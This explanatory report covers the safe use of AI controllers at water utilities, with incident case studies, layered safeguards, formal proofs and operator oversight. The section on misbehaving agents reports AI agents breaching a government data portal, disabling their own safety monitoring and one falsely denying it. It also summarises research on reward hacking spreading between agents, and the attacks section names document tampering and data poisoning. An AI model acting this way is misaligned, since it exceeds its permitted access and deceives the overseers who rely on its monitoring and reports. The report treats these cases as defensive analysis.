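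Water companies should be careful about copying a system that stops when data look wrong. Air traffic controllers could limit departures while engineers worked on the fault. A waterworks has no equally safe way to stop, so its controller should set aside the bad reading, return to conventional dosing and call someone.

### Amazon's missing addresses

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began late on 19 October 2025 in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes it to the software that keeps the internet addresses of a widely used database up to date. One program writes lists of addresses, called plans, and three independent copies of another program apply them.

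1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the live one, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy finally applied its plan, overwriting the newer one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was old, although it had just become the live one. Every address for the database disappeared.
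5. The deletion left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair, so people had to do it.

Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the recovery caused new failures. The system that manages AWS's servers tried to renew contact with all of them at once. This took so long that requests expired before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, so they marked healthy equipment as faulty and removed it from service. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

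AWS's account describes conventional automation, with no learned model. The original mistake belongs in the "wrong time" row of the chlorine table, because a command was safe when the program checked it but unsafe by the time the program carried it out. A water controller that calculates a dose and then waits for a slow connection could make the same mistake, so the equipment at the works should reject any command more than a few minutes old. AWS also plans to limit how much capacity its health checks can remove at a time. A utility could similarly limit how many pumps or probes its software may take out of service before a person checks.

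A smaller failure during the outage locked legitimate customers out of AWS's customer support site. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned wrong responses instead. Engineers often plan for components that stop responding but overlook those that return wrong responses that look valid.

For a utility that runs its controller in the cloud, the length of the outage matters most. An outage of fourteen and a half hours would outlast the example utility's full tanks at average demand. The utility would be safe only if it could keep both works running without the controller, possibly while its supplier was answering calls from every other customer.

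### Driverless cars in a power cut

Learned software was central to the fourth incident. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis began blocking streets. The outage also took down mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo had designed the cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

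According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first lights went out around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

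The city's account is worse for the company. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, that one ambulance lost 40 minutes, and that cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, which had caused the power cut that stalled the cars. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

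Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him. Having cars request confirmation when they are uncertain is a reasonable safeguard if only one in a hundred does so at a time. It failed here because the same event led many cars to request confirmation at once, and each one waited in traffic until its request was handled.

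A water supplier's help desk could fail in the same way. Suppose five engineers support 100 utilities, and each call takes ten minutes. They can handle 30 calls an hour, which is enough on a normal day. If a regional storm prompts every utility to call in the same hour, the last one waits more than three hours. Half-full tanks last only four hours at high demand. A company that relies on outside help should ask how many other customers could need it at the same time.

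Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power outages so that they request human confirmation less often in affected areas. This shortens the queue of requests, but it also removes human checks in the conditions where the software has operated least. That may be acceptable for a car that has already crossed thousands of junctions with failed traffic lights, but a chlorine controller in its first flood has no such record. Switching to conventional dosing would be safer than reducing the controller's requests for confirmation.

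### What misbehaving agents add

In these four incidents, software followed its instructions in circumstances its designers had not foreseen. AI agents can also get around their instructions. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two other cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to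 weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thinks the cause may have been harmless over-persistence, but it has no explanation it finds satisfactory.

These cases have little bearing on a controller that can only output a pump target and a chlorine dose, because it has no tool for reaching another organisation's portal or switching off a monitor. They matter much more for agents that a utility might use alongside the controller to tidy alarm lists, write control programs or keep maintenance records. If one of them disabled an important alarm while tidying the list, the night operator would be relying on an alarm that no longer worked, as FirstEnergy's operators were at 14:14. A single case is enough to add a row to the hazard table, but nobody can work out a failure rate from 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents completed properly.

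Agents may also affect one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

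Vaid measured behaviour in experiments, not at a working plant, so a utility should not expect 94% of its own agents to cheat. The way the cheating spread is more useful to know. Suppose one maintenance agent records a probe calibration by copying last month's figures, and other agents can read the entry. They may start doing the same, and the utility would lose its defence against drift at every probe at once. A diagram of separate agents would not show this common-cause failure. The spread of cheating also weakens the Australian Signals Directorate's suggestion that several agents could approve an action in place of a person, because approvers that can see one another's work are not independent, even if they run on different models.

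### Attackers

An attacker can deliberately cause any of the unsafe commands in the chlorine table, so a company does not need a separate list of consequences for security. Leveson and Thomas note that STPA also works for cybersecurity. Analysts keep the same hazards and add causes, such as an intruder who falsifies a reading or sends a command in the operator's name.

AI extends attackers' reach mainly by making expertise easier to obtain. Small utilities have had some protection because their equipment is old, varied and poorly documented, and few criminals would hire a specialist to study one town's waterworks. If software can do much of that study, more utilities become worth attacking, and one group can attempt many of them at once. The OT Cyber Coalition's warning that attackers now find flaws faster than traditional defences respond is consistent with this. But an attacker who gets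 into an office network still needs a route into the plant and a way past its protection layers to change the chlorine dose, and AI does not help much against physical safeguards such as a mechanical stop on a dosing pump.

An AI controller can be part of that route. It needs live data, regular updates and often a link to its supplier, and each of these connections gives an intruder another place to interfere. An intruder could also tamper with the supplier's training data, which could change the controller's behaviour months later. If the controller includes a language model, ordinary text such as a maintenance note may also influence it. A supplier with 100 utilities as customers is a more attractive target than any one of them.

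Tampering can look like wear, because slightly falsified readings would show the same pattern as a drifting probe. The utility might then send a technician when it needed a security team. Staff who find a probe that appears to be drifting should therefore compare its readings with a hand sample and check whether other instruments began to drift on the same day.

Attackers also undermine calculations that treat faults as independent. A probe and an alarm might fail by chance on the same stormy night only once in centuries, but an intruder can cause both failures and choose the night. The controller's worst credible action therefore includes anything an attacker could do using its connections.

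## Building limits and fallbacks that do not rely on the AI

No hazard analysis finds every fault or attack, so a utility also needs protection that works whatever the controller does. Engineers build this protection in layers. The innermost layer limits the numbers the controller may send. The layers outside it are, in order, a check against a model of the plant, a switch to a simpler controller, an independent safety trip and, finally, people working by hand. An outer layer is useful only if it still works when the inner ones have failed, which is hard to arrange.

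### Hard limits on commands

The simplest protection replaces any number outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted one, which engineers call clamping. Suppose the example utility permits chlorine doses between 1.2 and 3 milligrams per litre:

dose delivered = max(1.2, min(3, dose requested))

If the controller requests 30, clamping limits the pump to 3. This catches misplaced decimal points, garbled messages and crude attacks. Clamping uses no readings, so a faulty probe cannot disable it.

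Clamping the dose to a fixed range does not catch wrong values inside that range. It would miss a drifting probe that lowers the dose from 1.5 to 1.3 milligrams per litre, or a dose that is fine on a dry day but too low after a storm. A supplier's update could also remove the clamp if it sits in the AI controller's own software, so the local controllers at the works should hold the limits. A pump too small to deliver an overdose at full flow is a good backup, but its maximum dose rises as the flow falls. If it can deliver at most 3 milligrams per litre at full flow, it can deliver 6 when the flow halves.

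### Checking commands against a model of the plant

A command can be within its limits and still cause trouble hours later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The paper therefore defines a state as safe only if the system can stay within its limits from that point on.

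The same is true of water tanks. Suppose the example utility's tanks must never hold less than 6 million litres, and customers use 2.5 million litres an hour during a four-hour evening peak. If the AI fails while the pumps are off, conventional automation needs an hour to start them and can then supply 2.1 million litres an hour. Over the peak, the tanks lose:

1 × 2.5 + 3 × (2.5 − 2.1) = 3.7 million litres

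They therefore need 9.7 million litres when the peak begins. With 8 million litres and the pumps off, they would still be above the minimum but could no longer avoid falling below it.

A checker can prevent this by simulating each command before it reaches the pumps. In the simulation, the AI's command runs for five minutes and then conventional automation takes over. If the simulated tanks drop below 6 million litres at any point, the checker rejects the command. The checker only has to test whether the plant could recover from the command, not whether the command is a good one.

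The checker misses anything its model leaves out, such as a burst main that drains the tanks. Its predictions also become less accurate the further ahead it looks, because small errors in the model grow. Engineers can compensate with pessimistic assumptions, but these give the AI less freedom to wait for cheap electricity. For example, if they assume that peak demand is 20% higher, the tanks must hold 11.7 million litres instead of 9.7 million.

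Rejecting a command also leaves the pumps without a new one. Dai and colleagues point out that a generative model with an external checker only makes proposals, so separate rules have to govern what happens next.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture provides those rules. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance because it works while the system is running.

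*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

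Engineers can't check a flight command as easily, but they can still limit where it may take the aircraft. The Boeing 777's normal flight software is complex, while its backup uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the backup can handle. Similarly, the 9.7-million-litre rule lets the AI save electricity in any way, provided that conventional automation could take over the tanks at any moment.

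Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not verify the protection again when the main controller changes, which is very useful to a utility whose supplier keeps updating its model. They also warn that runtime assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller, so having it does not justify buying a bad controller.

The F-16 has an automatic system that takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system levelled the wings and pulled up. Its designers had ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which helps explain that ranking. Water operators are likely to lose patience just as quickly with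 a monitor that disconnects the AI whenever an air bubble passes the chlorine probe.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it returns control as soon as readings look normal, the two controllers may alternate every few minutes, which wears out pumps and, as Nesti and colleagues warn, can make the system unstable. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the simple controller keeps control permanently in the traditional design, while their own version can switch back. A water company can take a middle course by leaving conventional automation in charge until day staff have found the cause of the problem, which usually means paying more for one night's electricity.

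*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that uses checks at run time instead of verifying the backup controller in advance, so the backup can be as complex as a neural network. A waterworks has little reason to try this, because it already owns a conventional controller that its staff understand.

Simplex misses errors in the readings it shares with the AI. If the chlorine probe reads too high, the monitor finds nothing wrong and leaves the AI in charge. Conventional automation that uses the same probe would make the same mistake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that reasoning can be formally correct about a model of the world that is wrong.

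If the AI's computer crashes, it may also disable the monitor and prevent the switch to the fallback. Nesti and colleagues ran the AI and the monitor on one chip, with software that kept them strictly separate, and the fallback worked on a pendulum and a small rover. They chose one chip because vehicles have little room and power to spare. A waterworks has plenty of both, so it should use separate computers.

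### An independent trip

A safety trip takes one drastic action when a reading crosses a limit. It has its own sensor, logic and valve or breaker. At the example utility, a trip could close the outlet of one works when the outgoing water contains too much or too little chlorine. The other works would keep running at its normal output, and full tanks would cover the shortfall for 24 hours at average demand.

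The trip can catch a simultaneous failure of the AI, the checker, the monitor and the simple controller. It stays trustworthy because it only compares one reading with two limits. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, distinguish the complexity of a problem from that of the program written to solve it. The trip's problem is so small that engineers can examine the whole solution.

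A trip does not protect against hazards it does not measure. It can also do harm, since trips at both works in the same hour would leave the city supplied only from its tanks. And it can fail without anyone noticing, because a valve that has not moved for two years may have seized. Unless staff test the valve, nobody will find out until a trip has to move it.

### Working by hand

The outermost layer is a person with a test kit and a hand-operated valve. People can act on evidence that no sensor provides, such as a smell or a phone call from a school. Testing a sample by hand also reveals when a probe has drifted and is sending wrong readings to all the automatic equipment.

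Manual operation does not work for events that happen faster than staff can respond, or when one person has to run two plants. It also fails if the "manual" buttons are on a screen that sends commands through the same network the AI uses. Each plant therefore needs a panel wired directly to its pumps, and a printed table showing the right pump speed for each flow and dose.

### Why shared faults dominate

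Suppose the example utility's controller creates one dangerous situation a year in which the trip has to act. Engineers call this a demand on the trip. If the trip fails on 1 demand in 100, harm occurs 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years, which just meets the company's target.

Now suppose that 5% of those demands come from a sensor fault that also disables the trip, because both use the same chlorine probe. The trip never works in those cases, and still fails on 1 in 100 of the rest:

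0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 a year

Harm now occurs about once every 17 years, almost six times as often as before, even though the fault causes only one in 20 demands.

Buying a better trip hardly helps:

| Arrangement | Harmful events a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| One trip, no shared faults | 0.01 | 100 years |
| One trip, 5% shared faults | 0.0595 | 17 years |
| Trip ten times as reliable, 5% shared faults | 0.0510 | 20 years |
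| Second trip using the same probe | 0.0501 | 20 years |
| Second trip, fully independent | 0.0006 | 1,700 years |

Improving the inner layers can also do little to lower the rate. If a checker removed nine out of ten of the other demands but relied on the same probe, the rate would be 0.05 + 0.095 × 0.01, or again about once in 20 years. The company would see far fewer alarms and might conclude that it had become much safer.

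*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that two failure rates can be multiplied, as in the last row of the table, only if the failures are independent. The 1,700-year interval is therefore not reliable, because two trips with separate probes may still share a power supply, a careless technician or an intruder. If such causes made both trips fail on just 1% of demands, the interval would fall back to under 100 years.

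Checks and backups therefore have to be designed to be independent. The second chlorine sensor should work on a different principle, for example by adding a dye to the water and measuring its colour. Different staff should calibrate it on a different day. The storeroom's record of chlorine used is a third check that doesn't depend on a chlorine sensor. The main and backup software should also differ, or the backup will have the same faults, as it did at NATS. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where shared software faults are the main common-cause concern with digital controls and the established defence is to use different designs.

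### Proving that a controller stays within its limits

A proof can cover every situation that a model describes, including those that nobody has tested. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the task of producing such a proof into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may also be an upper bound on the probability of harm.

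For the example utility's tanks, the core of the world model is one line:

water in five minutes = water now + water pumped in − water used

The model also assumes a maximum demand and a minimum output from conventional automation. The specification requires the tanks to hold at least 6 million litres at all times. The proof has three steps:

1. The tanks start with enough water for conventional automation to keep them above 6 million litres.
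2. The checker passes a command only if this will still be true when the command ends.
3. If the checker rejects a command, conventional automation takes over, and by assumption it can keep the level above the minimum.

The tanks therefore never fall below 6 million litres, whatever the AI requests.

This proof does not mention the neural network, which would be very hard to verify. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. A proof about the checker and the fallback is much smaller, and it remains valid when the supplier replaces the model. It does not guarantee that the AI performs well, so the pumps might be safe and still waste electricity.

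Larger systems need longer proofs, but people may not have to read them. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people need to understand only the specification and the proof-checking program, which might be a few hundred lines long. An AI can search for the proof without anyone having to trust the AI. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists conditions for relying on such a proof. For example, the checking program must accept only valid proofs, and the mathematical definitions must capture what people mean by safety.

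### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into this approach. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), named balancing electricity grids as one possible demonstration. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system operate only within proven limits. The work would be split into three technical areas: building tools for models and proofs, training AI to produce controllers that engineers could verify, and using such a controller in a critical physical system.

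Dalrymple (2025) described how such limits might work on a grid in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. Engineers would turn a rule such as "never let voltage drop below X level" into equations. The AI would have to prove that its actions satisfied them, and a separate program would check the proof before the controller went into service.

ARIA has since moved away from that aim. In November 2025 it stopped the machine-learning area, for which it had set aside £18 million, and put the money into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities would soon arrive anyway. In May 2026 the programme shifted focus again, towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, let the existing ones finish,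 and gave £22 million to eight projects on proving software secure.

The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* describes one of the earlier projects, which covers safety specifications, test problems and software for coordinating car chargers, heat pumps and batteries on the grid. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of the plan, still lists energy dispatch and water operations as possible later uses, but the programme ends in 2027.

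ARIA attributed the change to the pace of AI, the urgency of cyberattacks and fading hopes of an international agreement on gatekeepers. It does not mention a failed trial, and the change does not show that proofs cannot work for a grid. But it leaves governments without the demonstration that the programme set out to provide, so it is risky for them to plan on buying a proven grid controller by 2030.

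### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the model and the specification. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. The one-line tank model, for example, does not include burst mains, so the proof does not cover a night when a main bursts.

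Steve Omohundro replies in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. Another commenter accepts that people can prove facts about a program's own behaviour, for instance that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it will never harm anything in the outside world is far harder, because the proof would have to describe that whole world. This seems right, and it suggests that a specification should contain claims like "the tanks never hold less than 6 million litres" rather than "the controller never harms a customer".

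Dalrymple replies that operators should continuously monitor whether the real system still matches the model, since the guarantee holds only while it does. This works well for the tanks. A burst that loses 100 litres a second would remove 360,000 litres in an hour, or 1.8% of their capacity, and the measured level would differ visibly from the prediction.

This approach works less well for chlorine, because cleaner river water and a drifting probe both lower the dose and leave the reading unchanged. The monitor needs a second measurement to distinguish the dangerous fault from the cleaner water, so the proof depends on the same independent sensor as the trip. More capable AI will make proofs easier to produce, but as Ammann acknowledges, trust then rests on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

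### When switching off the AI is dangerous

Switching off an AI controller is safe only if the service can do without it at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a car, which can stop in a safe place, with an aeroplane, whose backup plan may be to fly in circles. A water supply is more like the aeroplane because it has to keep running while the problem is fixed.

Suppose the AI lets the tanks run down during the afternoon because it plans to pump heavily that evening. At 6 pm, with 8 million litres left and the pumps off, the operator distrusts the plan and switches the AI off. The fallback, conventional automation, needs an hour to start the pumps, and in that time the tanks fall below their minimum. The fault is the company's rather than the operator's, because the company should have kept the AI within the range its fallback could handle.

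Switching off many controllers at once could also disrupt the grid. If a supplier warns 100 utilities about a fault and they all return to conventional pumping in the same minute, electricity demand could change suddenly, just as it could when many controllers follow the same electricity price. Where the tanks allow it, each utility should wait for a random interval before starting its pumps.

A good return to conventional operation has several features:

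- Conventional automation runs in the background on live readings, so its first command suits the plant's present condition.
- It takes over when the AI's commands stop, arrive late or fail a check, as well as when the operator presses the button.
- It changes pump speeds and doses gradually, unless the current settings are themselves dangerous.
- Alarms, logs and trips keep working when the AI's computers have no power.
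- Engineers update its settings whenever they change the plant. Otherwise, the fallback may suit the pumps of three years ago.

The company should also list the times when an automatic switch would do harm. The F-16 system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could be disastrous. At the waterworks, one such time might be during a transfer of supply between the two works, which the fallback should complete before doing anything else.

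### Isolating the control network

An intruder or a bad update that can reach every layer of protection can defeat them all. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. This has become harder because, as Dalrymple told ARIA, control links in power grids and water systems that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet.

The example utility's AI needs very little access. It can receive a copy of the plant's readings through a one-way link and send back a timestamped message with a pump target and a chlorine dose for each works. A gateway blocks everything else. The command limits, the checker and conventional automation are all on the plant's side of the gateway. The trip has no network connection, so a technician has to unlock a cabinet to change its limits. The supplier's updates go first to a separate copy of the controller, where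 staff can examine them.

The gateway is small enough for formal proof to be realistic, and Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as an early test of ARIA's tools. Good evidence for the idea comes from an American military research programme, cited by Ammann, in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with a crew.

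Isolation does not stop a harmful number in a correctly formed message, so the other layers are still necessary. It also does not stop a technician's infected laptop or someone who tampers with a probe. The company can at least find its forgotten connections by disconnecting the office network, the supplier and the internet for a day, with extra staff on hand, and seeing what stops working.

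## Keeping people able to supervise and take over

When the automatic layers fail, the service depends on people, whose job gets harder as the automation improves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, with examples from process plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, including many of the hardest ones. Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the plant, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation takes away the practice that would build this skill.

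An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects until the output swings around the target. Operators lose this sense of timing when they stop using it. An expert who takes over during a fault after years of watching screens may control the plant like a beginner, and may not know whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Chlorine dosing is easy to overcorrect because each change in dose takes 20 minutes or more to show up at the probe.

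Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too, and classroom teaching without practice does little to preserve it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Operators at a water company could likewise take over well for ten years after the company installs a controller, then less well as the older staff retire.

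Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Some manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator interrupted by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens, so operators cannot reliably supervise automation just by watching it. Alarms are needed to detect problems, and someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

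Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She argued from earlier research and did not claim that automation always makes people perform worse. One study she cites found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### AI advice in the control room

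Recent experiments support parts of her argument. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first of four groups had paper procedures and unsorted alarms. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that spotted faults early and suggested what to do.

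Everyone faced three faults. In the two simpler ones, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with only on-screen procedures. In the third, which set off a flood of alarms, the AI made almost no measurable difference. People made fewer errors in that fault when the alarms were sorted by priority, but with just over 20 people in each group and dozens of comparisons, that result could be chance.

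*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a supervisor told the volunteers during the alarm flood to concentrate on the reactor alarm, none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. Some people became confused when the AI's advice seemed to conflict with the written procedure, and stopped using the AI. One person shut down the whole plant while trying to close a window, because the buttons for both actions were blue.

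*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without the AI on the same simulator. The 25 or so with the AI were faster and felt less workload, but scored lower on situational awareness questionnaires. (According to the abstract, awareness increased, but the detailed results contradict this.) The plant was about equally safe in both groups. These results fit Bainbridge's concern, since people who are less aware of the plant's state would be less prepared if the advice stopped. But the volunteers had only an hour of training, and the two analyses probably share participants, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence about beginners.

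Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a test in which working operators did much better with automation. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant handled a compressor failure on a realistic simulator. During each run, they also had to discover that a valve had stuck open while the screen showed it as closed. A program that put the plant into a safe state cut the actions required from about 120 to 8, and a smarter alarm system cut the number of alarms from about 250 to 5. Response time, mental workload and the amount of gas burned off fell by 35–70%. The alarm system reduced mental workload but had little effect on the amount of gas burned off.

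This is good evidence that automation can free people to find a hidden fault. However, the plant had used the program for about 20 years, and the operators knew some valve would fail. A night operator has no such warning, and the fault may be in the automation itself.

### When people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

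Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on work that suited their jobs. Three of the nine did the same, and they found much weaker evidence of bias.

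Training may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people at the US Military Academy less susceptible than the general public, though the two groups also differ in other ways. It is unclear whether time pressure makes matters worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, reports that earlier results conflict and that the answer may depend on the task.

The example utility's operator is an expert doing real work, which is encouraging. But the operator may not check the controller at three in the morning, when it has been right for months and checking means going out to take a water sample. The company can't do much about the hour or the controller's track record, so it should make checking easier, for instance by putting a sampling tap and test kit next to the control room.

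### Evidence on skill loss

The best evidence on skill loss comes from medicine, where doctors repeat the same procedure thousands of times. During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. A 2025 meta-analysis cited in *Colorectal Cancer* combined 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants. With AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 20% more patients and missed 55% fewer adenomas.

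*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

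Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and 39.5% with it. After the AI was removed, their results showed no lasting improvement and, adjusted for differences between patients, did not differ significantly from those before AI. Experienced doctors' results barely changed throughout.

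The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a moderate fall in the odds of finding a growth would fit both. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, with a range from 11% to 47%.

Both studies may understate the danger for a water company. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and studies the picture all day, while a night operator whose controller chooses every dose gets no practice in choosing doses, and may go years rather than months without it. No comparable study of water operators is available, so a company should measure its own staff's skills.

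### Nominal and effective control

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a review of the most capable general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes nominal authority from effective control. An operator has nominal authority if the rules permit an override, but has effective control only if they can also notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs.

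The review attributes the gap between them partly to automation bias and to software that acts faster than people can check. Systems may also pursue a badly specified goal, or behave differently in conditions unlike their training. In the review's example, a grid company uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a dangerous switching operation that looks like normal procedure. The operator, short of time and facing many alarms, has no practical way to tell that the advice is wrong and approves it.

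Thapa and colleagues drew on 226 sources, 40 of which dealt with control authority. They caution that such counts reflect what people have written about, not how often incidents happen. The distinction is still useful because a company can test for it. They propose measuring the time from the start of a fault to its containment, which includes detecting the fault, confirming that the alarm is real, interpreting it, getting any approval, acting, and checking that the action worked. A fast alarm does badly on this measure if nobody knows how to act on it.

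### A time budget for the example utility

Suppose a storm muddies the river at night and the AI controller leaves the chlorine dose at its minimum. Engineers have set both the automatic return to conventional dosing and the trip too loosely, so neither reacts. An alarm that compares the dose with the cloudiness of the incoming water sounds after 10 minutes. Flow is low, so the water takes 60 minutes to reach the first homes. The operator needs 40 minutes at each works to confirm the fault, correct the dose, and shut a valve just before the first homes to hold back the bad water.

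| Minutes after the fault | One works affected | Both works affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alarm sounds | Both alarms sound |
| 50 | Operator has contained the fault | Operator has contained the first fault and starts on the second |
| 60 | No bad water gets through | Bad water from the second works reaches homes |
| 90 | | Operator contains the second fault, 30 minutes too late |

Both works may well be affected, because they run the same controller and the same storm hits both. The operator is nominally in control of both but can effectively control only one, so at average output the second would send customers over 400,000 litres of badly treated water in those 30 minutes.

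The condition for undoing a bad action in time now has to include the number of works:

time to alarm + (time per works × works per operator) < time until harm

With two works, the left side is 10 + (40 × 2) = 90 minutes. Even an instant alarm would not fix this, because the second works would stay uncorrected until minute 80. To save both, one operator would have to deal with each in less than 25 minutes.

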